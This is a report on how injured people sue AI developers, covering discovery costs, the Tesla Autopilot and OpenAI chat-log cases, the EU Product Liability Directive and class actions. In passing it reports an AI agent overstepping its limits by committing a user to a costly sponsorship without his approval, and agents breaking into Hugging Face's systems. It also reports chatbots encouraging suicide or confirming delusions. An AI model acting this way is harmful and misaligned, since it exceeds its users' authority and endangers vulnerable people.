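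Some of the evidence belongs to companies outside the lawsuit. A patient suing a health insurer over an automated denial of coverage may need test results from the company that built the software, or from a contractor that did the testing. She has to serve each with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, and each can have its own lawyers object. When federal judges order an outside company to comply, they must protect it from significant expense, so the patient may have to pay part of its costs.

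### How much discovery is too much

Federal Rule 26 limits discovery to what is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. The judge considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information, their resources, how much the evidence would help, and whether the burden of providing it outweighs its likely benefit. California's state courts have a similar limit.

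When a judge decides whether to order a developer to produce evidence, the developer's wealth and its control of the evidence both favour the plaintiff. A small amount at stake can count heavily against her. Suppose that preparing a sample of past decisions from hiring software would cost its developer $200,000. A judge might well order a developer to spend that much in a case over a death, but probably not in a case brought by one rejected applicant who lost $60,000 in wages. Without the sample, the applicant's case is weaker. European claimants have traditionally had much weaker rights to an opponent's documents, though new EU legislation on defective products partly addresses this.

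### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI has produced the most detailed fight so far over chatbot records. The newspapers wanted users' conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The two sides argued for months over whether OpenAI had to keep the logs, and in June 2025 Judge Sidney Stein ruled that it did, despite its privacy objections, according to Law360.

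OpenAI then proposed to search a sample of 20 million conversations and hand over only those involving the newspapers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that even conversations with no newspaper content could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Wang thought that three safeguards protected users: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

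In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. She also ordered the company to hand over parts of its president's journal but put off deciding whether to penalise it, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

A similar sample could be valuable in an injury case. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05 percent of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thinking. At that rate, 20 million conversations would include about 10,000 such messages even if each conversation had only one message, enough for an expert to estimate how often the chatbot responds dangerously. But a judge may give more weight to privacy when the subject is suicide. The estimate could also help the developer. Microsoft, which the Times is also suing, has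 used 8.2 million logs from its own chatbot to argue that the chatbot seldom reproduces articles.

The Times can afford all this. edgar.tools, a site that presents companies' financial filings, lists the Times's spending on generative AI litigation as about $11 million in 2024 and $13 million in 2025. The New York Times Company says in its *Form 8-K* (2026) that it reports these costs separately because the cases are "discrete, complex and unusual". The New York Times Company (2026) reported another $4.2 million for the first quarter of 2026. In *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増*, 久遠 (2026) gives a figure of $3.8 million for the third quarter.

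Those amounts add up to $32 million, leaving out the second quarter of 2026. They cover more than one lawsuit and all kinds of legal work, so discovery in the OpenAI case accounts for only part of the total. A firm that spent $32 million on a case for a 40 percent fee, with a 40 percent chance of recovery, would need damages of $200 million to break even on average. The Times made an operating profit of $121.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

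### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon's sister Neima sued Tesla on behalf of the estate in 2021, and Angulo sued the following year.

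The plaintiffs most wanted the "snapshot", a package of data showing what the car had detected before the crash. They began asking for the crash data in May 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) recounts that Tesla found some video and logs, searched its servers for the snapshot using the car's identification codes, and concluded that the car had never sent it. A magistrate judge told Tesla in March 2024 to produce whatever it had. The two sides couldn't agree on how to put his instruction in writing, so they went back to court in May, where Tesla said it had nothing more.

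That summer, the plaintiffs recovered the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, according to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that this could destroy the evidence. In October, he searched a forensic copy of the computer's contents and within minutes found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

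The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule in their favour without a trial. In April 2025, she found that the company had been negligent but that there was too little evidence of intent. She ordered it to pay the lawyers' and experts' fees connected with producing and testing the data. She refused to impose a harsher penalty, partly because the plaintiffs had the data by then, with three months left before trial. If they had been unable to find or afford the hacker, they would have gone to trial without the snapshot or any proof that Tesla had it.

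The jury saw a video made from the data. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 miles an hour. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee, while Tesla's lawyer argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

In August 2025, the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, reports that the jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share came to about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). The dispute over the data may have raised the award. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably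 had a "significant impact", though nobody can separate its effect from that of the other evidence.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending after business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cut would leave punitive damages of about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

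Tesla has since settled other cases, including one over a 2023 crash in which a driver's car hit a parked fire engine. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the terms are confidential. Settling before trial also keeps a company's internal documents from being read out in open court.

In a separate death case, a judge was much harsher about Tesla's handling of discovery. Tesla had said it could not find certain test reports, and the judge called that claim "not credible", according to Electrek. flyingpenguin's *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire*, a blog post that quotes the ruling, says Tesla later produced 123,000 pages without file names or other identifying data. According to the post, the judge found that Tesla had done this to make the pages more expensive to review. At 100 pages an hour, reading them would take one person 1,230 hours.

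### The burden on defendants

Companies complain that discovery lets plaintiffs with weak claims extract settlements. The Supreme Court agreed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), warning that the expense of discovery can push defendants to settle even weak cases. Ulmer and colleagues likewise say that the economics of AI litigation "shift dramatically" once a claim survives the motion to dismiss.

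Suppose a plaintiff has a 10 percent chance of winning $1 million from a developer, so her claim is worth $100,000 on average. In discovery, the developer would spend $500,000 searching emails and removing personal details from logs, while she would spend $30,000. Leaving aside the cost of a trial, she would accept anything above $70,000 and the developer would pay up to $600,000. If they split the difference, they settle for $335,000, more than three times the value of her claim.

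The example works only because she can pursue the case cheaply, which someone injured by an AI system seldom can. The threat is more realistic when plaintiffs in an earlier case have already paid for the experts and exposed the documents, but by then the developer has also done much of its document search. Some of the pressure to settle also comes from what the documents contain, and a claim isn't weak if the developer settles because its emails prove it was careless.

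Expensive discovery is less common than developers' complaints imply. In the Federal Judicial Center's survey of cases from 2008, the median defendant spent $20,000 on the entire case, including lawyers, and only about one in twenty spent more than $300,000. But a suit over a frontier model would probably be among the expensive ones, so developers have more reason to complain than the median defendant.

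Judges can limit the cost by ordering discovery in stages. The developer could first produce the system prompts, moderation logs and safety tests for the version involved. If these contained no sign of a known danger, the parents' firm could drop the case before either side paid for a search of the emails. Any such sign would give the firm a better reason to pay for the rest of discovery and a stronger argument that Rule 26 allows it.

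## Rules that move the burden of proof to the developer

A plaintiff normally has to prove every part of her case, even when the developer holds most of the evidence. Courts and legislatures can ease this burden without making developers pay for every injury. They can let her first prove something that is cheaper to prove, then leave the developer to disprove the rest.

| Rule | What the plaintiff shows | What follows |
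|---|---|---|
| Inference from the accident (res ipsa loquitur) | The accident is of a kind that usually results from carelessness | The jury may find the developer careless without more evidence |
| Rebuttable presumption | A fact named in the law, such as a broken safety rule | The court treats the product as defective unless the developer proves otherwise |
| Reversed burden | Usually the injury and its cause | The developer has to prove that it took care |
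| Forced disclosure | A plausible claim | The developer must hand over evidence, sometimes on pain of a presumption against it |
| Adverse inference | The developer lacks records that it should have | The court assumes that the records would have helped the plaintiff |

### Inferring carelessness from an accident

Res ipsa loquitur is Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who could not say how it had happened. The English court reasoned that barrels do not fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, so it was up to the owner to explain the accident.

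California courts traditionally set three conditions. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness, the defendant must have had exclusive control of whatever caused it, and the plaintiff's own voluntary conduct must not have contributed. The parents of the 19-year-old would struggle to meet the last two, because their son's messages shaped the chatbot's replies and he took his own life.

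Ramakrishnan proposes a version for AI models that drops the question of control. It would apply when a model has clearly malfunctioned, which he defines as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or other people. Courts could use these two definitions separately or together. Encouraging a user to kill himself would qualify under either definition, as would confirming a psychotic user's delusion that his family wants to murder him.

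After proving such a malfunction, the parents could take their case to a jury with no further evidence of carelessness, and the jury could find for either side. Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version in which the jury must find for the parents unless the developer proves that it probably took reasonable care. Under both versions, the parents would still need the psychiatrist to prove that the chatbot contributed to the death, but they might not have to pay for the engineer, their most expensive expert. Ramakrishnan thinks this matters because many of the leading outside testers used to work for AI developers and may still own shares in them.

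He argues that a serious malfunction is strong evidence of carelessness because the developer either missed a risk that some precaution would have revealed or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. This is less convincing for a product used on a huge scale. If a million suicidal people talk to a chatbot each week and its safeguards fail for one in 100,000 of them, there are ten failures a week, but a jury might reasonably think that a developer with such a low failure rate had been careful. Under the weaker version, the developer could argue this and the jury could accept it.

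The rule could also reduce what the public learns, because a plaintiff who doesn't have to prove carelessness has less reason to search a company's emails. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawyers' investigations have helped start car recalls, but he expects the prospect of punitive damages to keep plaintiffs investigating. That seems right for deaths, where large sums are at stake, but less plausible for smaller injuries. Without the rule, though, many claims for smaller injuries would never reach a lawyer, so the public would learn nothing from them. The public may lose more information through early settlements, because a developer facing a malfunction rule has more reason to settle before it hands over its documents.

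### The EU Product Liability Directive

Ramakrishnan's rule is only a proposal, but the European Union has adopted *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which applies to products that companies place on the market from December 9, 2026. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. They don't have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

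Under the directive, software counts as a product even if people use it over the internet, and an AI developer counts as its manufacturer. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. Supplying it in exchange for personal data counts as commercial for most uses of that data. Information is not a product, so a developer may argue that a chatbot's messages are information. Claimants have a good answer in the directive's preamble, which states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable" for the resulting harm.

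The start date will cause disputes too. The old rules still apply to products already on the market, but a software update that substantially modifies a product makes it a new one. Courts will have to decide whether replacing the model behind a chatbot counts as a substantial modification.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Financial loss alone, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not qualify. The directive therefore would not help a job applicant rejected by faulty software, or a user like Sebastian Heyneman. Yao recounts that Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he ended up paying nearly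 4,000 euros to attend. Such claimants have to rely on other national laws.

**Disclosure (Article 9).** Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the material in an easily understood form, and the developer may have to compile new documents from its records. This could save the claimant many hours of an engineer's time. But the directive does not give her American-style depositions or set rules for evidence held by outside companies, and the developer can ask for her evidence too.

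The Belgian government acknowledges that Article 9 goes beyond Belgium's existing rules on producing documents, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies. The briefing also warns that many EU countries don't treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged, so a claimant might obtain some that an American plaintiff could not.

**Presumptions (Article 10).** The court must presume that a product is defective in any of three situations:

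- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes

If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume causation. In complex cases, if a claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" after disclosure, the court must presume a defect or a causal link once she shows that it is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complexity, and she does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. This presumption probably helps claimants more in Europe than it would in America, because many European courts ordinarily demand a high degree of probability, while an American civil plaintiff need only show that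 her claim is more likely true than not.

Suppose the 19-year-old's parents live in Croatia and the chatbot was released there in 2027. They could use his messages to obtain the developer's safety tests and moderation logs, then argue that encouraging suicide is an obvious malfunction, or at least that a defect is likely. They would still want a psychiatrist to show that the chatbot was a likely cause of his death. The developer could try to rebut each presumption.

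Under the directive, the developer also cannot reduce what it owes even if a third party contributed to the harm, and it cannot limit its liability in its terms of service. A court can still reduce the award if the victim was at fault.

### Which countries have adopted it

A directive takes effect mainly through national legislation. The 27 member states have until December 9, 2026 to pass it, and many will be late. The table combines Reed Smith's survey from summer 2026 with Wolf Theiss' more recent *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and south-eastern Europe.

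| Latest known status | Countries |
|---|---|
| Adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Draft not yet adopted in November | Austria, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Poland, Romania |
| Draft prepared by the summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps by the summer | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia |
| No known public progress by the summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

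Some of the countries in the lower rows have probably made progress since then. Germany was already among the furthest along. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported on December 1 that the new rules would cover apps and AI systems from December 9.

If a government is late in transposing the directive into national law, a claimant generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. Bulgaria's draft law addresses this gap by applying retroactively to products released on or after December 9.

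National versions may also differ. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain. The directive generally forbids national laws that are stricter or more lenient than its text, so courts may have to decide whether the looser wording is allowed.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

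The European Commission proposed a companion law in September 2022 for claims that do depend on fault. It left national law to decide which losses count, so it could have helped some victims of discrimination or financial loss. A court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system, even before the victim sued, if she had asked for it and been refused. The court would have presumed that a defendant that disobeyed the order had broken its duty of care.

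The proposal would also have made causation easier to prove. Normally, a victim who proves that a developer tested too little must also show that better testing would have changed what the model did. Under the proposal, the court would have presumed the link between the fault and the AI's output if she proved that the defendant broke a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm, that the breach was reasonably likely to have affected the output, and that the output caused her damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the judge found the link excessively difficult to prove.

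The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025, saying that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, was enough. But the Act mostly sets duties for companies and powers for regulators, and does not itself give injured people a right to compensation.

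One gap is harm during testing. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate over who should answer for such harm. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in the summer of 2026. The Product Liability Directive would not help a victim like Hugging Face because it recognizes only natural persons as injured parties. A developer can also escape liability by proving that it never placed the model on the market or put it into service.

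### Missing logs as evidence

American judges can sometimes tell jurors to assume that evidence a company destroyed would have hurt its case. That does little for a plaintiff if the company never kept the records. The EU directive partly addresses this problem by requiring courts to presume a defect when a product lacks a logging capability required by law, provided the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The AI Act requires such logging for high-risk systems, but most general chatbots are not in that category, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules.

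In 2019, an expert group advising the Commission went further and proposed that when a producer fails to log information or give the victim reasonable access to it, the court should presume whatever the missing information would have proved. Yao would make "forensic logging" part of a developer's duty of care, so a plaintiff could argue that poor logs were a breach. In a dispute like Heyneman's, a complete log would show whether the user approved the sponsorship.

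The expert group's version seems better because it ties the penalty to what the missing records would have shown. If the moderation logs for the 19-year-old's account are missing, a court could fairly presume that the developer's filters had flagged his messages, but not that the chatbot caused his death, since the logs would not have settled that. Any such rule also encourages developers to keep private conversations for longer, so a legislature would have to specify which records they must keep and when they may delete them.

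### Rhode Island's S0358

A Rhode Island bill, S0358, would have courts presume that an AI model had the state of mind required for a legal wrong unless the developer rebutted this. Fraud, for example, normally requires the speaker to know that a statement is false or not to care whether it is true. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes the bill as making developers of certain models liable for injuries to people who were not using them, if the model's actions would count as negligent or intentional wrongs by a human.

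Under the bill, if an AI agent tricked a shopkeeper into sending goods to its user, the shopkeeper would not need an expert to testify about what the model "knew". Nor would she have to prove that the developer was careless, so this part of the bill is close to strict liability. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, by contrast, would still let the developer argue that it had taken care. The bill would probably not help the parents of the 19-year-old, because he was the user.

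The bill was pending in the state senate's judiciary committee in June 2025 and does not seem to have become law.

### What a presumption is worth to a law firm

In the standard example, a $400,000 case with a 40 percent chance of recovery and a 40 percent fee breaks even at damages of $2.5 million. Suppose a presumption lets the firm do without an engineer and most of the document review, cutting its cost to $200,000, and raises the chance of recovery to 50 percent. The firm then breaks even at $1 million ($200,000 / (0.4 × 0.5)). Most of the improvement comes from the lower cost, which alone would reduce the figure to $1.25 million, while the better odds alone would reduce it only to $2 million.

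This assumes the firm knows from the start that the presumption applies. Developers will often dispute whether it applies, arguing that the chatbot did not malfunction or that proof was not excessively difficult. Suppose this dispute costs the firm $50,000 and the firm has an even chance of winning it.

| When the firm learns whether the presumption applies | Break-even damages |
|---|---|
| Before it takes the case | $1 million |
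| Early in the case, so that it can drop the case if it loses the point | $1.5 million |
| At trial, after it has prepared the full case | $2.5 million |

In the last row, the firm spends $450,000 for a 45 percent chance of recovery, so the presumption doesn't make smaller claims affordable. The EU's presumption for complex cases may have the same problem, because the court applies it only after considering what the developer has disclosed. A presumption triggered by a refusal to disclose could apply sooner. Ramakrishnan also says that his rule must be predictable to encourage people to sue, which is a good reason to define a malfunction narrowly.

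### Will blameless developers pay?

Any rule that helps plaintiffs who have little evidence will sometimes make a careful developer pay. How often this happens depends mainly on what share of the developers it applies to were careless. In a hypothetical example, plaintiffs win 60 percent of cases against careless developers and 10 percent against careful ones under the ordinary burden of proof, and 95 and 40 percent when the burden is reversed.

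| 100 cases | Extra wins against careless developers | Extra wins against careful developers |
|---|---|---|
| 80 developers were careless | 28 | 6 |
| 40 developers were careless | 14 | 18 |

A reversed burden looks reasonable in the first row, which might describe chatbots that urge users to kill themselves, but much worse in the second, which might describe plausible but mistaken medical advice.

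In the EU, a developer can be liable for a defective product even if the developer was careful. It can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. Countries can remove this defence in some circumstances, and Finland plans to keep excluding it.

A developer that has documented its safety tests can rebut a presumption for less than it would cost an injured person to investigate the same facts. A small company that was equally careful but kept poor records may have to settle.

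## Class actions, coordinated proceedings and arbitration clauses

Plaintiffs with the same complaint can also make a case affordable by sharing its cost. Suppose a chatbot has injured 1,000 people. The shared work, such as searching the developer's documents and testing the model, costs $4 million, and proving each person's medical history and losses costs another $20,000. The cost per plaintiff is then $24,000 ($4,000 + $20,000). With the same 40 percent chance of recovery and 40 percent fee as before, the break-even damages are $150,000.

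| Plaintiffs | Cost per plaintiff | Break-even damages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,020,000 | $25.1 million |
| 10 | $420,000 | $2.6 million |
| 100 | $60,000 | $375,000 |
| 1,000 | $24,000 | $150,000 |
| 10,000 | $20,400 | $127,500 |

The first row is unrealistic, because a firm with one client would prepare the case much less thoroughly. The last row matters more, because the break-even damages cannot fall below $125,000 if each plaintiff needs $20,000 of individual work, however many people join. A job applicant who lost $60,000 in wages would still be left out. Pooling therefore helps people with small losses only if they can prove nearly everything together.

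American law has two main ways to pool claims. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, and the result binds everyone who has not opted out. In a coordinated proceeding, each plaintiff keeps a separate lawsuit, but one judge manages the shared pretrial work.

### What a class action requires

Federal Rule 23 sets the test for class actions in federal courts, and most states have a similar rule. The group must be so large that naming every member as a party would be impractical. Its representatives must have claims typical of the group and protect the other members' interests. The members' claims must also share at least one question whose answer would help resolve them all (commonality). If the members seek money, the shared questions must usually outweigh the individual ones (predominance), and a class action must be better than other ways of resolving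 the dispute.

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a discrimination suit on behalf of about 1.5 million women, the Supreme Court made commonality harder to show. Wal-Mart had left pay and promotion largely to local managers, and the Court found nothing that tied their decisions together.

A judge normally decides whether to certify a class, which allows the case to proceed as a class action, after some discovery and often after hearing experts. The lawyers therefore spend heavily before they know whether they will represent a whole class or a single plaintiff. If the class is certified, the cost per person becomes very small. Suppose 100,000 people share $4 million of common costs and $1 million for sending notices and payments, and the lawyers expect a 25 percent fee. With a 40 percent chance of recovery, the lawyers break even if a successful case would recover $50 million ($5 million / (0.25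 × 0.4)), or $500 per person.

### One algorithm, many conversations

AI can make certification easier or harder. If Wal-Mart had put every promotion decision through one program, an expert could have tested that program for bias, and the result would have mattered to every woman in the class. A chatbot can make certification harder, because a bank that once showed all its customers the same web page may now give each of them different advice. Developers also build some randomness into language models, so two customers who ask the same question can get different answers. But if the chatbot replaced human advisers, who also said different things to different people, a class action is no harder than it was before.

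The litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends rents, illustrates the first effect. Renters accused landlords of fixing prices by handing their pricing decisions to the same program. The landlords replied that they were free to reject its recommendations. If they often did so, the renters might need evidence about each building. By October 2025, 26 landlords and property managers had agreed to pay more than $141 million in total, so the renters did not have to win that argument against those companies at trial.

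*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer turned him down. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. A collective action resembles a class action, but people have to sign up to take part, and courts apply a lenient test at the first stage. Workday objected that employers used its tools in different ways and that the group could be enormous, since its software had processed 1.1 billion rejections in the relevant period. Lin thought the alleged use of one scoring system was enough to justify notifying other applicants, and that the size of the group was no reason to refuse. She did not decide whether the software discriminates. After discovery, Workday can ask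 her to break up the group, and evidence about each employer's settings could support that request.

The families suing OpenAI over suicides would probably fail the predominance test, because the conversations and the person's history differ in each case. Claims about something OpenAI did to all its users fit a class action better. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two users who say OpenAI misled them about privacy, because outside contractors read conversations without users' consent. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports another that followed in October, alongside new suits by eight state attorneys general. Even a privacy claim can raise individual questions if the law requires each user to have relied on a particular promise.

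Legislatures influence how well a claim suits a class action when they decide what a plaintiff has to prove. The main evidence is the same for everyone if a law makes the developer liable for building a biased tool, but it varies if the law makes each employer liable for each decision. A law can also prohibit the use of a tool regardless of the outcome. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant argued that an AI-scored video interview amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts bars employers from requiring. On that theory, class members did not have to show why CVS had turned them down.

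### Harms that only a group can prove

A group can sometimes prove a harm that no member could prove alone. Suppose screening software rejects 5,000 older applicants, and tests show that a fair version would have rejected about 4,000. The bias caused about 1,000 of the rejections, but nobody can tell which ones, because two equally fair programs would choose different people. The chance that bias caused any one applicant's rejection is only 20 percent. That is too low to prove causation, so all 5,000 could sue separately and lose.

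A court could instead calculate the total harm and divide it equally among the applicants. If each lost job was worth $60,000, the developer would pay $60 million and each applicant would get $12,000. About 4,000 people would receive money for a loss they did not suffer, and the other 1,000 would get a fifth of what they were owed, but the developer would pay for the harm it had caused and no more. American courts have mostly refused to do this in mass injury cases, so it would probably require legislation.

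A related problem arises when a wrong is significant only in total. A language model would work just as well without any one obscure novel in its training data, so a claim for the developer's profits from that novel is worth almost nothing. Had the developer left out all such novels, it might have had no product to sell. The copyright holders as a group seem to have a strong claim, but American law does not generally recognise a claim that belongs to a group but to none of its members.

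### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors obtained the largest class settlement against an AI developer so far by suing Anthropic for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on the books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. The following month he certified a class of copyright owners whose books were in two of the pirate libraries.

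The judge could certify the class because Anthropic had treated every copyright owner the same way, and the lawyers could identify the books by matching file lists against copyright records. He excluded a third collection because its files were too hard to identify. A claim that Anthropic's models reproduced the authors' sentences would have been much harder to certify, because the court might have had to compare each book with the models' output and examine how users had prompted them.

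Under copyright law, the authors also did not have to prove their individual losses. For deliberate infringement, a court can award between $750 and $150,000 per work. The final list had about 482,000 works, so Anthropic faced potential damages of between $362 million and $72 billion. Less than six weeks after certification, it agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per work. In December 2025, the class's lawyers asked for $300 million of this in fees. That would leave roughly $2,500 per work, which many authors have to split with a publisher.

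A writer with one book could not have recovered more than $150,000 alone, so few contingency firms would have taken a case that cost $400,000 to litigate. Some writers think they can do better outside a class. The journalist John Carreyrou and others sued Anthropic, Apple, Google, Perplexity AI, Nvidia and xAI together, but a federal judge ruled that they must bring a separate lawsuit against each company, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*. They will have to pay for some of the same work several times.

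### Small payments and large fees

Class actions over consumer products often pay far less per person than Bartz. Apple agreed in 2025 to pay $95 million to settle claims that its voice assistant, Siri, had recorded private conversations, with payments capped at $20 per device. The Federal Trade Commission's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) found that in the median settlement it studied, only 9 percent of people who received a notice filed a claim. The lawyers' fee is usually much larger than anyone else's share. Brian Fitzpatrick's *An Empirical Study of Class Action Settlements and Their Fee Awards* (2010) found that fees in 688 federal settlements averaged about a quarter of the recovery, though the proportion was lower in the largest settlements.

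Small payments to class members matter less if the purpose is to make companies careful, because a company's incentive depends on how much it pays, not on who receives the money. The more serious objection is that the lawyers may settle for too little. Like a contingency lawyer with one client, they may prefer a quick fee to a long trial, and nobody in the class has enough at stake to watch them closely. The judge must approve the settlement, but by then both sides are arguing for it.

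Defendants complain that certification can combine many small risks into one so large that no company would dare go to trial, even with a good defence. Anthropic made this argument when it asked to appeal. The argument had some merit, since even a 5 percent chance of paying $72 billion is an expected loss of $3.6 billion. But much of that exposure came from the damages Congress had set for each work, and the judge had already rejected Anthropic's main defence.

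### The ChatGPT cases in California

The families suing OpenAI in California have used a coordinated proceeding instead of a class action. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together twelve suits, five from Los Angeles, five from San Francisco and one each from San Diego and Alameda. Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs had petitioned for coordination. Of the first eight cases, five were over deaths and three were brought by people aged 30 to 48 who said ChatGPT had caused them to develop delusions. All eight blamed the same model, GPT-4o, for harm in or after April 2025.

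The test for coordination is much looser than Rule 23. The judge considers whether the cases share significant questions, how far each has progressed, whether separate courts might issue conflicting rulings, and whether coordination would help the parties settle. The petition relied on a 1992 decision, *McGhan Medical v. Superior Court*, in which an appeal court favoured coordinating 600 breast implant suits even though they involved different implants, makers and injuries. The ChatGPT suits have far more in common than those did. Coordination does not require a joint trial, so each family can still present its own evidence of causation.

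OpenAI supported the petition, since coordination spares its staff from repeating the same depositions. Two plaintiffs opposed it, the parents of Adam Raine and First County Bank, which is suing over the killing of a Connecticut woman by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) attributes the objections to a single plaintiffs' lawyer. The Raines had an obvious reason to object, because their case was the oldest and the order froze discovery motions and arguments over the complaints until a new judge took over.

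By December 1, the proceeding had grown to 33 cases under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the common work costs $4 million and each case needs another $20,000, the growth from 12 cases to 33 would cut the break-even damages from about $2.2 million to $880,000. A death case probably needs more than $20,000 of individual work, because each requires its own psychiatric evidence, but the saving on common work would be the same.

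Lower costs may also attract new firms. Tech Justice Law filed two of its three October suits with McKool Smith, a large trial firm, and expected all three to join the proceeding. The lawyers who lead a coordinated proceeding usually do most of the work that the cases share, and courts often make the other plaintiffs' lawyers contribute a percentage of their recoveries toward it.

One ruling can now help or hurt all 33 plaintiffs. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as "a software-based service" (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). If Schulman agrees that it is not a product, the plaintiffs could all lose their products liability claims and have to rely on negligence and other theories.

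The state proceeding cannot cover suits in federal court. Soelberg killed himself after killing his mother, and his estate is suing OpenAI separately over his death. A federal judge refused in April to dismiss or pause that suit, finding that the state cases would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI and the two estates may therefore have to pay for some of the same work twice. Federal courts can coordinate suits from different federal districts through multidistrict litigation.

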